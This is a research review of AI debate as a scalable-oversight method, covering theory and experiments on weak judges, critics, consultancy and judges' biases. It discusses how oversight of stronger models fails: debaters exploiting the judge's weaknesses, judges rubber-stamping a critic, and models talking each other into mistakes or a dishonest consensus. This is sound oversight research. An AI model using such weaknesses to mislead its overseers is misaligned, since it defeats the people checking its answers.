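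A diverse jury can achieve this even when each juror is easy to exploit. Three jurors who each misjudge a different 1% of steps would always reach the right majority verdict, because no two would be wrong about the same step. Eleven jurors who all misjudged the same 1% would be no safer than one. An accountant and a lawyer are more likely to have different blind spots than two accountants.

Choosing jurors whose errors are unrelated may not be enough if the jury is small. If three jurors' blind spots fall at random among 100,000 kinds of step, about 30 kinds will be blind spots for at least two jurors, and a debater only has to find one of these to mislead the majority. With 11 such jurors, the chance that a majority would misjudge any given kind of step is less than one in a billion. A jury of language models would probably do much worse, since Kohli found that nine of them were worth only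 about two independent jurors. Even a varied human jury would share whatever biases nearly all people have.

### From ideal players to trained ones

The proofs show that a weak judge's verdicts can favour the truth on questions much harder than those she could answer herself, if three conditions hold. The debaters must play well enough, an honest opponent must be able to find the flaws in an argument or estimate where they might be, and the judge must be right about the small claim at the end of the debate. The proofs can't show that any particular pair of language models, or any particular judge, meets these conditions.

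Training may not produce the players in the theorems. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left, and then lose to whichever of them starts lying again. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a good strategy of manageable size, but not that training would find it. Their proof constructs the strategy using a procedure that consults the correct answers at every stage. They note that nobody could run this procedure, since finding those answers could take exponentially long.

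In an early attempt, described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model to act as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, and say the models' size doesn't fully explain it. But the models had only a billion parameters, and the estimator was trained to match another model's verdicts rather than to win the game in the theorem. The result shows that correct incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will succeed, but it is weak evidence about whether a stronger pair would fail in the same way.

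Experiments also have to show whether ordinary arguments break down into claims that people can judge, and how often a capable opponent misses a flaw. That miss rate is the *f* in the account example, and a judge needs at least a rough idea of it before she can learn anything from an opponent's failure to find a flaw.

People who use a system after its training may be in a weaker position than the judge in any of these models. Irving and colleagues suggest that a trained system could give its answer without a debate. The user then has to rely on the training having worked, and she can't tell from the answer whether it did. In the 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate, a second model still looks for flaws, but no person judges anything, and the user trusts the answer unless the second model objects. This user can at least infer something from the lack of an objection.

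## Experiments in which the judge lacks evidence or skill

The first tests of debate with written arguments used questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposite answers to human judges. In a second study, they gave the debaters another turn. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

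Debate did better in two later studies that hid the story from the judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters could reveal short quotations, and human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a consultancy. As Zhang and colleagues point out, many of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to bring up that evidence. But debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

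*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models made judges more accurate. Accuracy rose from 48% without any arguments to 76% after a debate for model judges, and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

### Finding the right sentence

Much of these gains may come from the quotations. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and the story mentions only once that he had found a stowaway. A debater who quotes that sentence has almost settled the question. The judge doesn't need to be good at reasoning, because the debater has found the evidence for her, much as a search engine would.

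Although the software has verified the quotation's wording, the judge still has to trust that no other sentence in the story changes its meaning. Her reason for trusting this is that the opponent had read the whole story and would have gained by quoting such a sentence. A judge who can check only a few facts can be misled even when the checks are reliable, because she may confirm something true but irrelevant and then side with whoever said it.

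If debate helps because it retrieves information from the text, giving the judge the text should help at least as much. Kenton and colleagues tested this on three tasks with hidden articles, and all four of their model judges did best when they read the article themselves. Debate was a partial substitute for reading, which could be valuable when a text is too long for anyone to read. But the result doesn't show whether debate can help a judge who has read everything and still can't work out the answer.

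### When there is nothing left to reveal

To find out, Kenton and colleagues added five tasks with no hidden article. These included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one task combined text with images. They used 128 questions from each task. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much smaller model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on these tasks too, though the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But on the text-only tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better answering questions directly than after a debate. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's apparent gain could have been chance.

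Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. Debate gave the two judges of intermediate ability little or no benefit, possibly because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a little training in judging might help.

They also tested what happens when the arguer chooses which answer to defend. In open consultancy, where a single consultant does this unopposed, the judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, as we would expect from judges who defer to it. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some more of the right ones.

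This trade isn't always worthwhile. On the tasks with hidden articles, the arguer chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often, and open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts there than open debate. But if the verdicts are going to train the arguer, catching its mistakes may matter more than average accuracy, because a judge who always agrees also rewards the mistakes.

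### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but in their debates the opponent is a critic that may agree with the proposed answer. The critic is a second copy of the model that proposed it. The critic first gives its view. The two then make two rounds of speeches, in which neither can change sides, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy on the same proposed answers.

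The problems were 976 programming exercises, which hidden tests could mark, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that agrees with everything. To calculate it, we first take the answers that really are wrong. If the judge rejects *H* of them and accepts *M*, and also rejects *F* right answers by mistake, its F1 score for wrong answers is

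2*H* / (2*H* + *M* + *F*).

We then do the same for right answers and average the two scores. Suppose 61 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 61%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38, because its F1 score is 0.76 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong ones.

The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in three formats. The last column gives the score of the critic's own decisions to agree or disagree, calculated from its published error rates.

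| Arguers and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
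| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for Gemini, 15.7 for Opus and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pairing, where a point is one hundredth. The differences for the other two pairings were 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. For those two pairings, the experiment could have missed real gains of up to about three to five points.

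In the three successful pairings, the judges mostly improved on consultancy by accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, these mistakes fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%, with Opus from 27.7% to 18.5%, and with Qwen from 16.0% to 8.7%. The judges rejected right answers about as rarely as they did under consultancy.

The puzzles also show that a one-sided argument can help a judge recognise right answers while making wrong ones more convincing. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected a right one in 21.0% of its verdicts and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. After hearing the consultant, it rejected a right answer in only 2.5% of verdicts but accepted a wrong one in 27.7%.

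### How solid are the gains?

A reader of the researchers' forum post about this work worried that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy, which rose less than macro-F1 but still by 10.8 percentage points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. On code, at least, the gains did not come merely from giving the judge more to read. When the researchers added a second independent consultant instead of a critic, the larger Qwen pairing's score barely changed and the smaller one's fell.

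The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. The main prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while the debate score rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. This reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more robust estimate. They didn't repeat this test on the puzzles, so the Gemini and Opus gains might also depend partly on the prompt.

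Surprisingly, telling a judge to check made it worse, perhaps partly because some of its checks were wrong. In one debate, both arguers correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because it thought the program would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one the judge quoted prevented this. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or did harm. They suspect that the weak judges' own reasoning led them to disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

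In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 6.4 for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. They don't count the smaller Qwen pairing as a success. In total, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks.

In two of the three pairings on mathematics, judges scored higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but no higher than they did from the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 from the answer alone, 0.75 after a debate and 0.68 after a consultancy. The smallest Qwen judge scored 0.63, 0.58 and 0.54 respectively. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that full consultancy often persuaded these weaker judges to agree with the consultant wrongly.

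Correct verdicts are also hard to interpret in mathematics. In a pilot debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, the proposer reached the right final number, but the critic accepted the most important step of the argument without checking it. A judge who accepted the answer would be counted as correct, even though nobody had established that the argument worked.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

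Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the first condition. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic scored about 12 to 19 points higher than the judge did when it saw only the answer. The two were level in the smaller Qwen pairing, and the critic was worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing. All the strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the pairings where debate failed, so a critic doesn't help every time checking is easier than solving.

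To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and record whether each judge had done any checking of its own. The judges in the three successful pairings had done some checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate was 67% under consultancy and 53% under debate. No person verified the labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

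One of the programming exercises shows how a judge can verify a critic's claim. The program had to build a tree, which is a branching diagram of points. A point's size is the number of points below it plus one for the point itself, and the sizes had to add up to a requested total. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that a tree with *n* points always has a total of at least 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. The judge worked out the case of three points for itself and found that the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, although the program would accept a request for 3 or 4.

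The judge might never have found that case on its own, but once the critic raised it, the judge could do the arithmetic. The result gave the judge direct justification for thinking that the program was wrong, and would have done so even if the critic had been unreliable.

In another exercise, the gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program treated 0 as a special case and gave the right result, but the program contained no such special case. The judge declared the program correct with 99% confidence, though it could have found the error by following three lines of code.

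A judge that checks an answer can still miss the mistake if it checks the wrong thing. When judges wrongly accepted an answer to a puzzle, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's idea of the rule and confirmed that the answer followed from it. For instance, Opus 4.5 accepted a consultant's claim that a grid consisted of four copies of a pattern, some of them flipped, and verified rows that the consultant had already checked. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the claim. In the debate about the same puzzle, the critic raised an objection and then dropped it, but the objection prompted the judge to test a different feature, and the judge rejected the answer.

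### Would copying the critic have done as well?

A judge can benefit from a good critic without verifying its claims, by repeating the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairings, copying the verdict would have scored 0.90, 0.74 and 0.86, about the same on average as the judges' own scores of 0.91, 0.77 and 0.83.

In the gpt-oss pairing, copying would have lowered the judge's score from 0.79 to 0.73. The first condition therefore seems to be the main predictor of the scores. If we know the critic is better than the judge, we can get most of the benefit by following the critic, even if no one verifies its claims.

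Another result suggests that the critic largely determined the debate score. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy, which has no critic, but stayed at about 0.84 in debate.

Still, equal scores don't prove that the judges copied. A judge that works through a sound counterexample will reach the same verdict as one that simply believes it. Their verdicts differ when the critic is wrong, and Elasky and colleagues later looked at those cases. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly. For the larger Qwen judge on code, it was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify.

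This may overstate the critic's influence. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The Qwen judge's recall fell between these values, so it didn't always copy. The critic's influence may not explain the whole drop, either. Questions that fool a strong critic are probably harder than average, as the researchers note, and the judge would have done worse on them anyway. To measure the influence, we would need the judge's verdicts on the same questions without the critic, or with a critic whose verdict the experimenters had reversed.

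These critics had no reason to mislead anyone. If a critic did try to deceive the judge, the judge would have some protection only if it checked the objections instead of copying the critic. Even an honest critic is safe to copy only if somebody knows how good it is. Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with the judge on a small set of marked answers before using debate. This would show how good the critic is, at least on questions that somebody can mark.

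The critics' error rates also give a rough estimate of *f*, the probability that an opponent will find a mistake if there is one. The critic rejected 78% of the wrong answers in the Gemini pairing and 73% in the larger Qwen pairing, but only 49% in the Opus pairing. The Opus critic's approval raised the probability that an answer was right from 61% to 74%, while the answers it rejected were wrong 92% of the time. A judge should therefore give this critic's objections much more weight than its approval.

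Critics' objections are less reliable in debates about code than in debates about puzzles. The critics rejected a right answer in at most 1.7% of puzzle debates, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates. Elasky and colleagues think a false claim about a puzzle's rule is easy to test against the examples, while a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that isn't running it.

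Five pairings are too few to establish either condition, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both might also just be signs of a more capable pair of models. Because the judge and critic always came from the same family, they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another company would have exposed.

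### What the rebuttals added

The novice in Goldman's account judges the experts by what happens after the first objection. Elasky and colleagues removed this evidence by showing the judge only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the scores changed by no more than about one point, and between 94% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that one round of debate worked as well as three.

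So dialectical superiority can't explain why these judges did well. Something in the critic's first statement helped them, and that statement contained both a verdict and reasons for it. To test whether the reasons mattered, experimenters could show the judge only the word "agree" or "disagree". If the judge did just as well, the reasons would have added nothing to what the judge gained from the verdict of a reliable critic.

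The result is weaker evidence against Goldman's idea as applied to people, because these arguers were copies of one model. They also couldn't change sides, so a critic whose objection had been refuted could not concede.

In one puzzle debate, the critic worked out the correct answer but misread the proposer's answer, claiming that the seventh number in one row was 7 when it was 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its claim. A judge could have seen who was right by looking at the row, even before either of them replied, whereas counting replies would only have shown her that each had answered the other.

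The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that this format isn't really adversarial. The critic may agree, and both arguers can be right, so the experiment resembles a grader with an assistant more than a contest. Elasky and colleagues accept this description. Their results show that an independent check can help a weak judge, but they don't test the original proposal's claim that in a contest, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

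### Letting the arguers settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest between the models altogether. In their method, two models that disagree look for the point on which their disagreement depends. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and they continue for up to five turns. The judge sees the discussion and gives the final answer.

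Their experiment is closer to Goldman's problem than most, because the arguers were different models that had reached different answers on their own. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one model in the pair was right. The main judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered only 19.6% of these questions correctly by themselves.

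With disagreement resolution, the judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate and 57.0% with two arguments written separately, without any exchange. Standard debate was no better than picking at random between the two arguers' answers, which would have given the right answer 50% of the time because one arguer was always right. Most of debate's improvement on 19.6% therefore probably came from narrowing the options.

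With GPT-4o and Claude as arguers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to decide a dispute, while stronger judges can learn something from the conflict.

The arguers reached a consensus at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini then adopted it in at least 99.5% of cases. "Verify" seems too strong a word for this, because a judge that almost never rejects a consensus isn't filtering out the wrong ones. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the arguers agree on the correct answer, which would also explain why a stronger judge has less to gain from the method.

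Their consensus isn't much like agreement between two independent experts either. When GPT-4o had to choose between keeping its answer and adopting its partner's, it switched about 86% of the time. In 50% of its choices it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in 36% from the right answer to a wrong one. Agreement from a model that switches so often adds little to its partner's answer, just as the followers' agreement adds little to the guru's word in Goldman's example.

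Claude was right more often than GPT-4o on these questions, and Kimi more often than GLM. A judge who knew this and always followed the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more than the 62.1% for disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution did better than this rule for GLM and Kimi (67.6% to 64.9%), but much worse for GPT-4o and Claude.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the arguers follow instructions and reason honestly, and they warn that two models can talk each other into the same mistake. The honesty assumption is hard to drop, because a judge that adopts nearly every consensus would also adopt a dishonest one.

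### How large a gap can debate bridge?

Most of these studies describe the gap between judge and arguer by naming the models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure it. They used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a lead of *d* points should win with probability

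1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure ability imperfectly, since they depend on what people like. This complicates a study of oversight, because a model could gain a lead partly by being more persuasive.

The researchers rated each model separately as a debater and as a judge. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but weren't better at misleading a judge. The second result makes sense when two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, since any extra skill helps both sides. The pattern was similar on two of the three other sets of questions. On the third, neither rating changed much with general ability.

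Engels and colleagues take this as a promising sign that a specialised judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. But they estimate that with debaters 400 points above the judge, oversight would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate is extrapolated from fitted lines and assumes the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimates for the three other oversight games they studied were lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those games, so the comparison is biased in favour of debate.

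The judge's ability mattered a good deal in this study, whereas a stronger judge barely improved the debate scores of Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pairing. The difference most likely comes from how the arguers got their sides. When experimenters tell two equally able models to disagree, a weak judge has no reason to copy either one, so it must follow the argument or guess. A critic that chooses its own position gives the judge a verdict to adopt, and so do two arguers who reach a consensus. Weak judges did best in those formats, but those were also the formats in which a judge could do well without understanding the arguments. Experimenters could test whether such a judge would notice a bad verdict by giving it, without warning, a critic instructed to mislead it.

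## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and biases

A judge often has an opinion before she reads any arguments. She may have a view about the subject, or expect the AI to be right because it usually is. Many experiments avoid such opinions, for example by asking about stories the judges have never read. Two groups of researchers have instead studied how these opinions affect judges' verdicts.

### Expecting the AI to be right

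Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed each one freely with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Each person received three questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and one that it had answered incorrectly. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. The researchers hoped that this simple debate would reduce *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

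Participants answered correctly 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

These figures combine two kinds of mistake. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. They also got about 82% of the other 576 right, which means that their scepticism led them to reject about 100 correct answers, more than the 72 wrong ones they corrected.

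Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had avoided the model's error. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer this time, so the participant could have been right by deferring to it. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The remaining 12 included slips and cases where the participant had learned nothing useful. Questioning the model therefore exposed at most about a fifth of its errors (40 of 192).

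Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Those who read them typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for those who didn't. Readers were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Readers did worse on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 wrote six research questions about each of its own answers, and half of the 106 freelancers received them. These freelancers were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so Recchia and colleagues again found no advantage over accepting them. Experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer.

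### Finding nothing against an answer

After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. One explained, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

This reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose a freelancer thinks GPT-4's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that her research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time. If she finds nothing against it, she should raise her confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%.

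But her average confidence in wrong answers should still fall. Out of 100 wrong answers, she would expose 20 and stop believing them, while her confidence in the other 80 would rise to 79%, so the average would drop from 75% to 63%. Bayes' rule implies such a fall for any judge who finds useful evidence and weighs it correctly. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so as a group they gave too much weight either to finding nothing or to whatever support they found. They were still somewhat sensitive to the truth, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

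It is less clear that confirmation bias was the cause. Every freelancer saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so nobody knows what they would have concluded without it. A novice researching hearsay might find webpages that support the same wrong answer even if she had never seen GPT-4's. A group that did its research before seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate these explanations.

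Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the transcripts of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. This is some evidence that they succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, rather than by patiently cross-examining it. But people may also send more messages about harder questions.

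### Beliefs about the subject

Carro and colleagues studied what people already believe about the subject. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including images of black holes, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements for each topic. For example, someone who wrongly believes nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

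The researchers collected verdicts from 507 people and tried to balance those who began with the true general belief against those who began with the false one. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters and consultants. Each side in a debate had three turns of up to 100 words.

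The debater defending the false statement also had to defend the false general belief. In the debate about supersonic flights, it argued that nobody could ban something that didn't exist. Its opponent pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who remembers Concorde can check this herself, which gives her direct justification for rejecting the false side's case. The rule probably made the false side easier to refute, because a debater free to choose its lies could have admitted that Concorde existed and lied only about American policy.

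Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues had the consultant defend each statement in separate sessions. If about half of these judges heard it defend the true statement, they believed the consultant about as often when it defended the false statement as when it defended the true one.

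Debate seemed to help people with a false general belief the most. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right. The accuracy of people with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

### Is debate really better than consultancy?

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests), meaning that a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect. But Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and a significant result for debate with an insignificant one for consultancy doesn't show that the two differ.

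In their figures, 53 of 92 debate judges were right after the arguments, compared with 39 of 80 consultancy judges. By a rough test, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two procedures were equally good. Comparing how much each group's accuracy improved gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests. However, the debate judges started ten points lower, perhaps because more of them had guessed badly. Unlucky guessers tend to do better when they think again, whatever they have read.

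An accuracy of 57.6% over 92 verdicts isn't clearly above chance either, because it is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 67%.

The same study contains more evidence, because people in its group discussions had first read a debate and answered alone. Combining the three groups gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight of them switched to the true statement and 25 switched away from it, which is very unlikely to be chance. Debate therefore probably moved people towards the truth, though by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen. The comparison with consultancy is still uncertain because, even with the larger debate sample, the difference in improvement has a *p*-value of about 0.1, mainly because only 80 people heard a consultant.

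Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something about the topic or only which debater to believe. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different one. For instance, they might read about the ban on supersonic flights and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as people who answered about the statement under debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

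The consultancy in this study was also easier to beat than open consultancy, because the consultant couldn't choose its side. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant, and this experiment doesn't provide one.

### Contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had already studied prior beliefs by comparing people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. People probably hold firmer opinions on these subjects than on quantum computers. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped people in both studies, but less in the earlier one.

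Firmer opinions might explain the smaller gain, since someone who has argued about vaccines for years has probably heard the debaters' points before. Carro and colleagues also note that their own judges started with lower accuracy, which left more room to improve. Both studies used claims with known answers. Their results suggest that debate can help people correct a mistaken belief about a fact, but they provide little evidence about disputes over values, where experimenters have no answer to score against.

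### Confidence, votes and discussion

If judges are more confident when they are right, a developer could use their confident verdicts and ignore the rest. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among people who had read a debate. Of the verdicts they analysed, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

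The threshold may not work after other procedures. Judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, although consultancy did not make them more accurate on average. A judge who feels 75% sure may have a good reason after a debate but not after a consultancy, so she can't tell from the feeling alone whether her confidence is justified.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Carro and colleagues put 216 of the debate judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups. By Condorcet's theorem, three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority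 62.8% of the time, which is close to the 62.5% observed.

Discussion made judges more confident but not clearly more accurate. Small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two language models that defended opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. A developer with several judges would therefore do better to collect their votes separately, which is also cheaper.

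### Models that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also tested eight models as judges. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement before and after a debate. The middle column shows the results when the researchers gave the model no belief, and the last column shows the results when they told it in its instructions that it held the false general belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief (%) | Assigned a false belief (%) |
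|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3 → 47.5 | 11.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 44.7 → 13.5 |

The models weren't weak judges on these questions. Without an assigned belief, the five larger models were right at least 84% of the time before reading anything, while people were right about half of the time. A debate can't improve the accuracy of a judge much if that judge is already right 93% of the time. The contrast in the paper's title between people and models may therefore reflect what they knew at the start more than how well they follow arguments.

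Only two changes in the middle column were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved, correcting 13 of its 198 verdicts and changing two from right to wrong. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 25 points, largely because of the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy also depended heavily on the order. When a model favours whichever argument it reads first, its failure is weak evidence about whether debate can correct beliefs.

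### What an assigned belief shows

People who hold a false belief about supersonic aircraft presumably don't know the truth, but Claude Sonnet 4 usually did. It chose the true statement 85% of the time without an assigned belief, and 13% of the time after the researchers assigned it the false one. They instructed the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective" and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The last column of the table may therefore show how each model balanced these instructions rather than how easily debate changes a belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

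Debate improved GPT-5.2's verdicts when it had no assigned belief. When the researchers assigned it a true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5%, and when they assigned it a false one, debate lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are easier to explain if the model was playing a role, since it could use the arguments of whichever debater agreed with its assigned belief to play that role better.

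The models' reported confidence also depended more on the belief they were assigned than on whether their answer was correct. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4, agreeing with the assigned belief added about 10 points of confidence to an answer, while being correct added only 3.5. When the assigned belief was false, the judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so keeping only answers above a confidence threshold, which helped with human judges, would have favored the wrong answers.

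Carro and colleagues tried to change the beliefs of three small models without stating the new beliefs, by adjusting each model's internal activity to resemble that of a model playing a character, such as someone afraid of flying. The method failed to produce the false belief in Llama and Qwen, which chose the false statement only 34% and 37% of the time with characters that should have held it. It damaged what Gemma knew, as even the well-informed characters lowered its accuracy from 72% to 62%.

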